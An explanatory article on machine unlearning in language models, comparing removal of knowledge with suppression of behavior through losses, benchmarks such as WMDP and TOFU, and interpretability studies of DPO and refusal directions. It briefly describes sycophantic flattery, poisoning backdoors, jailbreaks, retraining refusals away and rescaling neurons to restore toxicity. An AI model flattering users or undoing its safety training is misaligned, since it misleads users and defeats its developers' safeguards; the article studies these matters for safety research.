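# Unlearning harmful behavior and unlearning knowledge in language models

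## What unlearning a language model means

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove something it learned, without training a new model from scratch. The idea first drew attention because of privacy. When a person withdraws consent, a company has to remove that person's records from its model as well as its database. With large language models, the term has come to cover behavior as well as knowledge. Knowledge unlearning targets what a model knows, such as a passage from a novel or a laboratory procedure, while behavior unlearning targets what a model tends to do, such as answering a question about violence with encouragement. The two are easy to confuse because they use much the same training methods.

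### Where a model's facts and habits come from

A language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "Water boils at 100 degrees", a good model puts most of the probability on "Celsius". To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

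$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Whatever the model has learned is spread through $\theta$, so an engineer cannot delete a fact the way they would delete a row from a table.

Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this over a great deal of text. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* divides training into two broad phases, pretraining on large general-purpose datasets and post-training, which refines the resulting base model for particular tasks and better conduct. Web text contains facts and also ways of replying to people, such as insults, flattery, bad advice,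 and patient explanation. Learning both helps the model predict the next token, so pretraining can instill habits of response along with the facts.

Sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who offers an opinion but no evidence, can appear early in a model's development. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 model lineages through 741 checkpoints (saved copies of a model at successive points in training). They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, had the user state the opposite opinion, and measured how much more often the model dropped its verdict than after a neutral remark. In most lineages, the models gave in before post-training began. In OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps after the developers added instruction-style data late in pretraining. Post-training then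 changed it by roughly 0.15 or less, lowering it on one route and raising it on another. Post-training had far more influence on which questions the released model gave in on than on how often it gave in.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports a different division between pretraining and post-training. In the five model families it covers, base models already treated a claim in their context as evidence, but models began abandoning a stated answer when the user objected only with post-training. It is therefore unsettled how much of a given habit comes from pretraining, and the answer probably depends on the habit and the data. Both results fit the looser view that pretraining gives a model dispositions as well as facts, and that post-training shapes which responses the model produces.

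### The original definition

Let $D$ be the training data and $F \subset D$ the forget set, the part whose influence should go. An unlearning procedure takes the model trained on $D$ and returns one that behaves as if its developers had trained it on $D \setminus F$, that is, on $D$ without $F$. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, who would reserve the word "unlearning" for this sense, define the exact version as an equality between probability distributions:

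$$\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F) \overset{d}{=} \Theta_{D \setminus F}$$

where $\Theta_S$ is the model that results from training on a dataset $S$. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance (the starting values of the parameters, the order of the examples), so that two runs on identical data give two different models. The exact version is out of reach for large models. An approximate version asks only that the two distributions lie within some tolerance $\tau$ of each other, and it allows the comparison to look at outputs instead of parameters.

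An unlearned model should match the counterfactual model retrained without $F$, so it need not be silent about everything in $F$. Suppose $F$ is one newspaper's archive. A model retrained without it can still report who won an election, since other papers covered the election too, and a correctly unlearned model should report it as well. But if the archive taught the model some general skill that nothing else in $D$ would have taught, the unlearned model has to lose that skill. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained, without permission, on mathematical reasoning produced by another company's model. Refusing to answer the questions in that dataset would be little evidence of unlearning if the model had kept the improvement in mathematics that it got from them.

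The direct way to check an unlearned model is to train the counterfactual model and compare the two. This is rarely possible for a large model, partly because of the cost. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company xAI, took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips and cost $490 million. A developer would have to pay a similar amount for every deletion it wanted to check. It would also have to wait for each training run to finish. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, toward a practical limit of about nine months.

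Even with enough money, outside researchers would usually lack the original training data, which is why *FIT to Forget* (2026) uses a synthetic stand-in for its comparison. Often nobody can identify $F$ either. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a fact or a capability may derive from unknown records. No one could list, for example, the documents from which a model learned to be insulting.

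Researchers can still make the comparison on a small scale. The benchmark TOFU consists of questions about invented authors. These authors appear only in a short round of extra training, so repeating that round without some of them takes little compute. When even this is impossible, Yoon and colleagues recommend using a substitute and stating it openly, for example the last checkpoint before training on $F$ began.

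### Forget set, retain set and the loss

In most work on language models, the forget set is the set of examples that a method trains the model away from, whether or not they were in the training data $D$. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) narrows it to chosen positions within each example, such as the answer in a question-answer pair. The retain set holds examples on which the model should behave as before, and it usually stands in for everything else the model learned. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) builds one from text close in topic to the forget set (harmless academic writing, when the target is knowledge about weapons) and general text such as Wikipedia articles.

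The two sets enter training through a loss with two terms:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Training adjusts the parameters to make the sum small. The forget term goes down as the model moves away from its original behavior on the forget set, and unlearning methods differ mainly in their choice of this term. The retain term goes up when the model gets worse, or merely different, on the retain set. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes two usual choices for the retain term. One is the ordinary next-token loss on the retain set, and the other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the retain term counts relative to the forget term. If it is too small, the model loses abilities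 that nobody meant to remove, and if it is too large, the model's behavior on the forget set barely changes. Some conflict between the terms is normal because both act on the same parameters.

This formula does not include a retrained model. A low value of $L$ means that the model has changed on one collection of examples and stayed the same on another, which is much weaker than behaving as if $F$ had never existed. Most problems with unlearning claims begin with this difference.

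The simplest forget term is gradient ascent. Ordinary training changes the parameters so as to lower the loss on a text; gradient ascent takes the same step with the sign reversed,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta \, \ell(x, y; \theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and $\eta$ is the step size. The loss on the forget set rises and its text becomes less likely. Nothing in the step determines what the model should produce in its place.

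Preference alignment, the usual way to make a model's responses acceptable, does supply that information. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model to predict those judgments. The predictions serve as a reward, and reinforcement learning moves the language model toward responses that earn a high reward. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, called RLHF the mainstream approach at the time and objected to the amount of human-written text and computation it requires.

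Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one better and one worse, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Developers can also use DPO for unlearning by making a refusal the better response and the unwanted answer the worse one.

### An example of each aim

The example for unlearning knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 four-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on computer security. The questions are a proxy because a public list of truly dangerous ones would itself help an attacker. Academics and consultants instead wrote questions about the precursors, neighbors and components of dangerous knowledge, and dropped any that specialists flagged as sensitive.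 A low score (guessing gives 25%) suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score does not show that it could help, since making a weapon also takes the ability to put the pieces together.

Li and colleagues used the benchmark to test their own method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), whose forget term pushes the model's internal states on forget text toward a random direction. The forget set consisted of biology papers and computer-security text from the code-hosting site GitHub, without the WMDP questions, and the retain set was Wikipedia text. They did not apply unlearning to chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the computer-security questions. On MMLU,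 a broad test of academic knowledge, it fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

That last figure doesn't show that MMLU scores dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set. The Wikipedia text used as the retain set could not help the method separate ordinary virology from hazardous virology. Li and colleagues had also collected retain sets closer to the subject, but RMU did better when the retain set was clearly different in content from the forget set. Text that was too similar risked teaching the model what it had just unlearned.

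For behavior, the examples are harmful prompts, such as a request for the most efficient way to kill people, each paired with a response that no developer would want. Yao and colleagues built their forget set from pairs of this kind. The pairs can include prompts that weren't in the model's training data and responses that the model didn't write. Developers can collect them from user reports or from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad output. Because the pairs represent harmful behavior in general, the training also has to work on harmful prompts that are not in the set.

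For Yao and colleagues, success also meant a harmless reply to a harmful prompt rather than a low test score. Because they assumed they had no examples of good replies, they accepted irrelevant sentences or nonsense. They did not require the model to forget the facts behind the harmful answer.

Harmful answers are cheaper to collect than good ones, and gradient ascent takes about as much compute as light fine-tuning. In their experiments, unlearning achieved better alignment than RLHF with 2% of its computing time. If that result holds up, behavior unlearning is a cheap way to align a model, at least for developers with little money. Whether it holds up depends a good deal on how alignment is defined, since nonsense answers can count as success.

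Training that stops a model from giving harmful answers may remove what produces them or only suppress it. If it has been removed, restoring the behavior is no easier than teaching it to a model that never had it. Suppression leaves it in the parameters, though the answers no longer appear under ordinary prompting. Ordinary prompts therefore cannot distinguish the two, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cautions that the absence of an output does not prove a deletion. Harsher tests are needed, such as training the model a little further on related examples to see how fast the old behavior returns.

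## Knowledge and behavior as things to unlearn

The difference between suppression and removal generally matters more for unlearning knowledge than for unlearning behavior. If a developer wants a model to unlearn a procedure for making a toxin, unlearning has failed if the procedure remains in the parameters, even when no ordinary prompt brings it out. But a developer who wants a model to stop insulting users has achieved most of that goal once the model no longer insults anyone in normal use.

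| | Knowledge unlearning | Behavior unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A fact or a procedure | A disposition to respond in a certain way |
| What specifies it | Data, such as a set of documents | A policy on acceptable output |
| Success | No way of asking brings it out | The output is absent in normal use |
| Standard of comparison | A model retrained without the data | The policy |

Real requests often mix the two columns, and each row has its own difficulties.

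The simplest difference between unlearning knowledge and unlearning behavior is what gets removed. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) describes dangerous knowledge as an ability to access factual or procedural information, and toxicity as a tendency to produce abusive language. AI safety researchers were already separating facts from tendencies in 2023, and they noticed that skills such as programming fit neither category well. An online essay, *the case for unlearning that removes information from llm*, answers that most skills still depend on information that training could remove. For example, a model can't write Python without knowing Python's syntax. That seems right for programming, but it is less clear for a skill like persuasion, because nobody can say which facts persuasion depends on.

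The role of the forget set depends on what defines the target. When a company has to delete certain records, the forget set is exactly those records, but when the target is a behavior, the forget set is only a sample of it. The same can be true when the target is knowledge. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment whose target was any content related to Harry Potter, whether the model had learned it from the novels, blog posts or news articles. Because that target is a topic, someone has to decide what it includes.

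*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* distinguishes three levels of success in unlearning. An output can disappear while the knowledge stays in the parameters, the knowledge can weaken without going away, or the model can become equivalent to one trained from scratch without the forget set. The first level is enough for a developer who only wants civil replies, as long as the unwanted output disappears in normal use. For a product with customers around the world, normal use includes prompts in languages such as Thai, and Liu and colleagues note that unlearning with English examples does not guarantee the same result in other languages.

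Retraining without the forget set doesn't ensure that a model will withstand every attacker, even one who has the parameters, although the cyber-defense survey says a model equivalent to a retrained one should. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons images. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet it can draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because people's own photographs include the character. A model could therefore match its retrained counterpart and still produce what the unlearning request was meant to stop. For hazardous knowledge, the retrained model is a good standard only if nothing outside the forget set teaches the same thing.

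### Test cases

In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) count an AI system as knowing something if it has encoded the information in a way that lets it reproduce or act on that information under appropriate conditions. By this definition, a model that could write out a recipe for a poison but refuses every request for it still knows the recipe. They distinguish having information without acting on it from forgetting it imperfectly and from never having known it (or having forgotten it so exactly that the result is the same).

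Whether to unlearn behavior or knowledge depends on who might ask. Behavior unlearning is enough against a member of the public using a chat window, and the refusing model already meets that standard. Only knowledge unlearning would help against someone who can download the parameters and train the refusals away. The distinction is less clear in practice because it depends on which conditions count as "appropriate conditions". A model that gives the recipe after a few rewordings clearly had it, but if the model has to work the recipe out from ordinary chemistry with a patient user's help, there may never have been a separate item to delete. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and that removing all of high school chemistry would go much too far.

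A model needs no special facts to insult its users. Insults use common words, which the model also needs to recognize abuse in comments, translate a quarrel or write a villain's lines. Deleting those words would damage all of these abilities, and the model could still express contempt in polite language. The target here is therefore behavior, though it remains unclear whether the policy covers, for instance, sarcasm or a harsh review that the user asked for.

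Some experimental evidence also suggests that toxicity and hazardous knowledge call for different training. When Atil and colleagues applied the loss they had designed for hazardous knowledge to toxicity, toxicity fell by only 2–3%. A loss designed for toxicity lowered it by 6–24%. This evidence is modest, since it comes from four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and the better result came from the researchers' own method.

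A useful answer to a question about making bombs depends on both knowledge and behavior, because the model has to have the procedure and comply with the request. Researchers classify such answers differently depending on which of the two they have in mind. Liu and colleagues list instructions for building chemical and biological weapons among harmful behaviors, while Atil and colleagues treat the biosecurity questions in WMDP as a test of knowledge.

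Removing either the model's knowledge or its willingness to comply prevents the answer in ordinary use, but the two protections fail in different ways. If the model has only stopped complying, a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training) may restore the answer. If the model has lost the procedure, a user can supply the missing information in the prompt. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has a recipe from another source and needs the model only to explain the difficult steps. Unlearning the recipe would not stop that user, but a refusal might. A developer worried about bombs therefore has reason to want both protections and has to test for each separately.

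People who ask for a model to unlearn a book or song it can recite verbatim usually want a change in behavior, even though memorized text looks like knowledge. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah et al., 2026) treats suppressing recitation and erasing facts about a work as distinct goals. A model that can no longer recite the first Harry Potter book should still be able to say that the Dursleys make Harry sleep in the cupboard under the stairs. The paper's benchmark, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 songs and 50 books. It counts a passage as recitable if the model, given 100 characters of the text, assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact 100 characters that follow. Separate questions test whether the model still knows what the work is about.

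Even the forget set is hard to specify here, although the exact text is known, because the text is scattered through the training data. Jha and colleagues searched one training corpus for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found that runs of five matching words covered 94.2% of the song, and the matches came from at least 147 documents. Elsewhere they found the lyrics in a Python file and in a restaurant review.

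They then chose 50 works per model, used keyword search to assemble a forget set from a pretraining corpus, and ran one unlearning algorithm on six models. The number of passages the models could recite fell by an average of 21.4% in the works they wanted to suppress and 23.4% in the works they wanted to leave alone. Using the test passages themselves as the forget set suppressed recitation almost completely, but it also damaged other works and, in some models, general abilities. Apparently, knowing which text a model should stop reciting is not enough to determine which data belongs in the forget set.

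In the last of these cases, a model flatters the user instead of stating a fact it has learned. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) give the example of a model that has learned that Concorde was assembled in Filton but endorses a user's wrong guess when instructed to please the user. They argue that unlearning has to remove the link from the context to the behavior. Knowledge unlearning would make matters worse, because a model without the fact could not correct the user. Behavior unlearning fits, but it succeeds only if the model keeps the fact and reports it. The behavior also can't be specified as a list of forbidden sentences, because the model should agree with users when they are right.

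In data poisoning, an attacker slips a few examples into the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears. The target of unlearning is a behavior, but once a developer has found the poisoned examples, they form an exact forget set, and a model retrained without them is the natural standard of comparison. Yoon and colleagues report that existing unlearning methods often fail to remove the planted behavior. The WMDP benchmark targets knowledge, but experts decided which knowledge was hazardous, and no particular part of the training data defines it. Whether a target is knowledge or behavior therefore does not determine how to specify it or what to compare the result with.

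### Where researchers draw the line

The four points need not coincide, so researchers divide the field differently depending on which point they use. Liu and colleagues divide it by purpose. Removing the influence of data serves copyright and privacy, and removing a capability serves safety and alignment. They call both unlearning and add that the two are intertwined. They also present unlearning as an alternative way to align a model, so for them a method can be both unlearning and alignment.

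Bogen and colleagues divide unlearning by where the effect occurs. Targeted removal takes the influence of training data out of the parameters, and targeted suppression keeps content out of the outputs. By this division, most unlearning methods for generative models are suppression, including further training against undesirable content. They write that suppression methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning information and more closely resemble alignment. These methods also include output filters, which leave the model unchanged.

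Liu and colleagues would thus count lowering a model's WMDP score as removing a capability, while Bogen and colleagues would count it as suppressing outputs. A position paper, *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026), draws the boundary differently. It classifies changes to a model's weights or internal representations as ways to control capability, which it proposes treating as a separate goal from alignment. These disagreements are partly about wording, but they affect what a reader can infer from the sentence "the model has unlearned X".

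### The argument for a narrower word

Yoon and colleagues want to settle the matter by restricting the term. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Machine unlearning began with a definite target, the forget set $F$, and a definite standard, the model retrained on $D \setminus F$.
2. A request such as "forget how to help with bombs" has neither until someone adopts a policy. The policy might rule out only step-by-step instructions, or a good deal of chemistry as well. If a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone must decide whether it may still place the Eiffel Tower in the capital of France.
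3. Complying with a policy and losing the influence of data are different achievements, and a model can manage either without the other: it can refuse the questions and keep the skill behind them, or lose the data's influence and still give a forbidden answer.
4. When both achievements share a name, researchers test for the easier one and report the harder one.
5. "Machine unlearning" should therefore mean deletion defined by data. Other aims should go under names such as suppression, editing or alignment, and training a model to refuse harmful requests is alignment.

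The third step is the strongest, and the harmful pairs used for behavior unlearning make it stronger still. A forget set made of such pairs may contain nothing from the original training data. In that case

$$D \setminus F = D,$$

and the model retrained "without" $F$ is simply the original model, harmful answers included. Judged against that standard, perfect unlearning would change nothing. So a developer who trains a model away from such pairs must be aiming at something other than equivalence to a retrained model, whatever name the method has.

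There is also good evidence for the fourth step. The TOFU benchmark originally compared an unlearned model with a retrained one. It measured the probability each model gave the correct answer relative to wrong ones, then used a statistical test to check whether the two sets of ratios differed. Yoon and colleagues name later studies that used TOFU without the retrained model and counted a failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting. Many evaluations also use ROUGE, which measures how much wording a response shares with a reference answer. A model that refuses everything scores near zero and appears to have forgotten perfectly. A retrained model would often score higher, because it would still make sensible guesses that were sometimes partly right. ROUGE can therefore rank blanket refusal above behaving like the retrained model, which is the standard for successful unlearning.

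Drawing up a forget set involves subjective choices, as writing a policy does. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's images should cover family photographs, or pictures in which the person is only in the background. Similarly, removing every copyrighted picture of Spiderman still leaves pictures of people in Spiderman costumes. Yoon and colleagues contrast the subjective choices in a policy with the objective basis that a forget set gives deletion, but this contrast holds only once someone has fixed the forget set $F$. The behavior of the retrained model is then a matter of fact, whereas a policy determines both the target and the standard.

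Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), which uses the DPO loss without the preferred response, as methods that suppress the likelihood of outputs. They classify RMU as a method that obfuscates the model's internal states. By their definition, none of the three counts as unlearning unless the resulting model resembles one retrained without the data to be forgotten. This definition doesn't separate knowledge from behavior, because it would exclude most attempts to unlearn hazardous knowledge, as well as attempts to unlearn insults, but would include the removal of a poisoned behavior.

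### Objections and replies

Yoon and colleagues discuss five opposing views. One is that "unlearning" simply means making a model forget something, so the word applies to policy-driven work as much as to deletion. They accept that the work is valuable and object only to the shared name, because readers cannot tell from it which guarantee a method provides. This is a fair complaint about evidence, but a weaker argument for restricting an ordinary English word that most of the field already uses in the broad sense.

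Another view is that it is often enough for a model not to disclose something. Yoon and colleagues rightly accept this where the aim is only to control outputs, but not where the influence of the data has to be removed or where the protection has to survive later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues allow suppression to take priority over removal when it meets the practical requirements. Bogen and colleagues suspect that interested parties often care about suppression. As a precedent, they cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to keep certain results out of searches in the member states, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data.

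Whether non-disclosure is enough depends mainly on who can access the model's weights. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add filters, watch for attacks and update the model when one succeeds. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without those filters and retrain it to restore any behavior that returns after brief training. Withholding hazardous knowledge under ordinary prompts is therefore a poor safeguard for an open-weight model. Suppressing rudeness in the same way may be adequate, because someone who retrains a model to be rude mostly affects their own copy.

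The cost objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model to check a deletion. Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal can be hard to reach and still be a distinct goal, so the difficulty is no reason to redefine success. That is a sound reply about cost, but cost isn't the only obstacle. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) put Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters through the same training stages in different orders, then applied the same unlearning algorithms to each. The models behaved differently during unlearning, and their loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by more than 20% depending on the order.

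The result matters because gradient ascent and NPO ignore a model's training history. Yu and colleagues conclude that such algorithms can't match the retrained model in every case, and they call retraining equivalence an ill-posed target for them when training happens in stages, as it now usually does. The definition is still usable, since a developer who knows the training history can specify the counterfactual model. But the result weakens the case for reserving the term "machine unlearning" for its strict sense. If the usual algorithms can't reliably reach the standard even in principle, the term would describe very little of what anyone does to a large language model, though it would still apply to small, checkable cases such as TOFU.

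A further objection is that the retrained model may be the wrong goal. It may invent answers to questions it no longer has the evidence for, or give the unwanted answer because other documents contained it. Yoon and colleagues reply that deletion was never meant to guarantee accuracy or silence, and that a person who wants those things wants a policy. They are right, but they concede the main point for safety work, because people who want a model to stop explaining how to hurt someone do not care which documents it learned this from.

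The remaining view is to keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, provided that each qualifier comes with an explicit guarantee and a suitable baseline. This view is the strongest of the five because it fits both existing usage and the proposal by Atil and colleagues to study unlearning as a family of problems, much as post-training uses different objectives for instruction-following, refusal and style. Yao, Xu and Liu's work on harmful prompts already meets part of Yoon and colleagues' condition, since it did not claim equivalence to a retrained model.

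However, a qualifier that names only the target is not quite enough. "Behavior unlearning" doesn't specify whether the behavior is gone from the parameters or merely absent from the replies, and many readers will assume from the word "unlearning" that it is gone. Developers who make a claim about behavior need to state the policy, the prompts and attacks they tried, and whether their tests showed suppression or removal.

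## Where knowledge and behavior sit inside the model

Developers can distinguish knowledge from behavior by what they want to change, whether or not a model stores the two differently. If a model does store them differently, one loss is unlikely to suit both, and developers would need to know which one they are targeting before choosing a method. Interpretability researchers examine and alter a model's internal states to learn how it produces its outputs. Their evidence points to some differences between knowledge and behavior, but not to separate places for facts and habits.

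### How a model recalls a fact

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a vector of a thousand or more numbers. One part of the layer, attention, moves information between tokens. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately and adds a weighted sum of vectors to its hidden state $x$:

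$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Each term in the sum is one neuron. The key vector $k_i$ determines which hidden states activate the neuron, the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. In 2021 Geva and colleagues interpreted this sum as a memory, in which the keys match patterns in the input and the values make certain outputs more likely. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which locates the hidden states that a fact depends on, and edited facts by changing selected weights.

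Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used a variant of causal tracing to check whether post-training changes where a model stores facts. They gave a model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded its hidden states. Then they gave it the false statement "The city of Seattle is in France" and replaced a single hidden state with the recorded one. If this pushed the model's output from "FALSE" toward "TRUE", the hidden state at that token and layer carried information that the output depended on. They repeated the swap for every token and layer to map where this information sits.

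For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of the base model and the fully post-trained model had correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven datasets, one of which consisted of facts taken from post-training data. Inserting hidden states from the base model into the post-trained model also worked almost every time, while the reverse often failed. Post-training had apparently added new representations of the facts and kept the old ones usable.

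These correlations somewhat overstate how alike the maps are. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set values in the lower half of the range to zero, which hides any differences among the weaker positions. Even then, a single position differed by half the scale on some datasets. Causal tracing also shows where information affects an answer, which isn't quite the same as showing which weights store it. Still, the overall pattern is stable and also held for Mistral-7B.

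Du and colleagues got a different result for refusal. They averaged a model's hidden states over 128 harmful prompts and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states, and removing it can stop the model from refusing. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The base and post-trained models' refusal directions had very low similarity. Post-trained Llama refused 98% of harmful prompts. Removing its own refusal direction cut that to 1%, but removing the base model's lowered it only to 95%. But a direction separating true statements from false ones was nearly the same in both models.

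These results are weak evidence that facts stay in the same place inside the model while behavior moves. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful prompts, so there was little refusal in it to locate. Developers also add refusal to hold back harmful answers, so we can't infer from a change in the refusal direction what happened to the underlying tendency to give those answers.

### What preference training does to toxicity

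Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for that tendency in GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, on 561,808 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. The probe amounts to a single direction, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then searched the MLPs for the value vectors closest to that direction. These vectors mostly promoted curses, insults and sexual terms. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's hidden states lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

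So GPT-2's toxicity depends on the same kind of component that Geva and colleagues described as a memory. This makes it doubtful that knowledge and behavior can be separated by location, at least at the level of whole components.

Lee and colleagues next trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and the toxicity score fell to 0.208. Yet the parameters barely changed, each keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic value vectors were still there, but the model activated them less strongly. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the hidden states, which now mostly fell outside the regions that activate the toxic neurons.

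Most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, but with GPT-2's $\sigma$ an inactive neuron usually has a slightly negative $m_i$. A small change to its value vector therefore pushes the hidden state slightly in the opposite direction. DPO had moved many value vectors toward toxicity, and the negative activations turned those changes into a combined shift away from it.

Lee and colleagues could undo the training without any new data, so the training had clearly suppressed the toxic behavior rather than removed it. They multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which made those neurons easier to activate, and toxicity returned to 0.458 without harming the model's ability to predict ordinary text. This is better evidence than the similarity of 0.99, which doesn't prove that the behavior survived, since small changes to every parameter had produced a large change in output.

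However, their explanation of how DPO lowers toxicity turned out to be incomplete. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested it on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which Lee co-authored. In each model before DPO, they took the 256 neurons most closely aligned with a toxicity probe and set only those to their average activation after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by damping toxic neurons, this should have reproduced most of the drop in toxicity. It reproduced 23.9% of the drop in GPT-2 medium, the model the explanation came from, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

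The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, and the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether a neuron's value vector pointed toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Neurons pointing toward toxicity became less active, and neurons pointing away became more active. Copying the new activations of all four groups into the original model reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. The larger reductions are not very surprising, because the copy leaves out every neuron that DPO had shifted toward toxicity.

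Amplifying seven neurons could restore GPT-2's toxicity, even though damping 256 neurons explains only a quarter of the reduction under DPO. Multiplying a key vector by ten is a much stronger intervention than DPO's damping, so it can overwhelm shifts elsewhere in the network. Yang and colleagues' correction therefore changes the account of what DPO does but not the main conclusion. In all four models, the value vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals.

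These results fit a division between what pretraining builds and what post-training adds at least as well as one between stable knowledge and changeable behavior. Post-training left both the locations of facts and the toxic value vectors largely in place, so knowledge was not the only thing that stayed stable. Refusal changed most, and it had mostly come from post-training.

### One loss for hazardous knowledge and another for toxicity

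Atil, Gupta and Passonneau read the same findings as a reason to design separate unlearning losses. Their starting point is RMU, which Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write as

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,\| h(x) - c\,u \|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\,\| h(x) - h_0(x) \|^2$$

Here $F$ is the forget set, $R$ is the retain set, $h(x)$ is the hidden state at one chosen layer, and $h_0(x)$ is the hidden state of the original model at that layer. The vector $u$ is a random direction of length 1, fixed before training, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector. The loss uses no correct answers or list of facts. Its first term pulls the hidden states for forget text toward one arbitrary point, and its second term keeps those for retain text close to their original values.

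Dang and colleagues worked out why this makes a model answer badly. If training succeeds, every token of forget text has a hidden state close to $c\,u$, so the later layers receive nearly the same vector whatever the question was. The scores they assign to possible next tokens then vary randomly around values that do not depend on the question, and the model produces wrong or nonsensical answers. The analysis also shows that RMU works poorly in the middle and later layers because the forget term fails to converge when the hidden states are longer than $c$. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, adjusts $c$ to the length of the hidden states.

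Scrambling the hidden states may or may not delete the knowledge. Li and colleagues tested CUT, an earlier version of their method that pushed hidden states in the direction from an "expert" prompt to a "novice" prompt instead of toward a random vector. They trained linear probes on half of the biology and computer-security questions in WMDP, and at every layer the probes did only slightly better than guessing on the other half. This suggests the answers can't easily be read from the hidden states, though Atil and colleagues note that brief retraining can often restore unlearned knowledge.

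For hazardous knowledge, Atil and colleagues replaced the squared distance in RMU with a cosine loss:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\left[\, 1 - \frac{h(x) \cdot u}{\|h(x)\|\,\|u\|} \,\right]$$

In this version, the length $c$ cancels out, so only direction matters and the problem that Adaptive RMU was meant to solve no longer arises. The retain term is changed in the same way. The weight $\alpha$ is adjusted by reinforcement learning during training, because the best value differed a good deal between models. In the toxicity experiments, the final weights ranged from 0.41 for Olmo3-7B to 78 for Mistral-7B.

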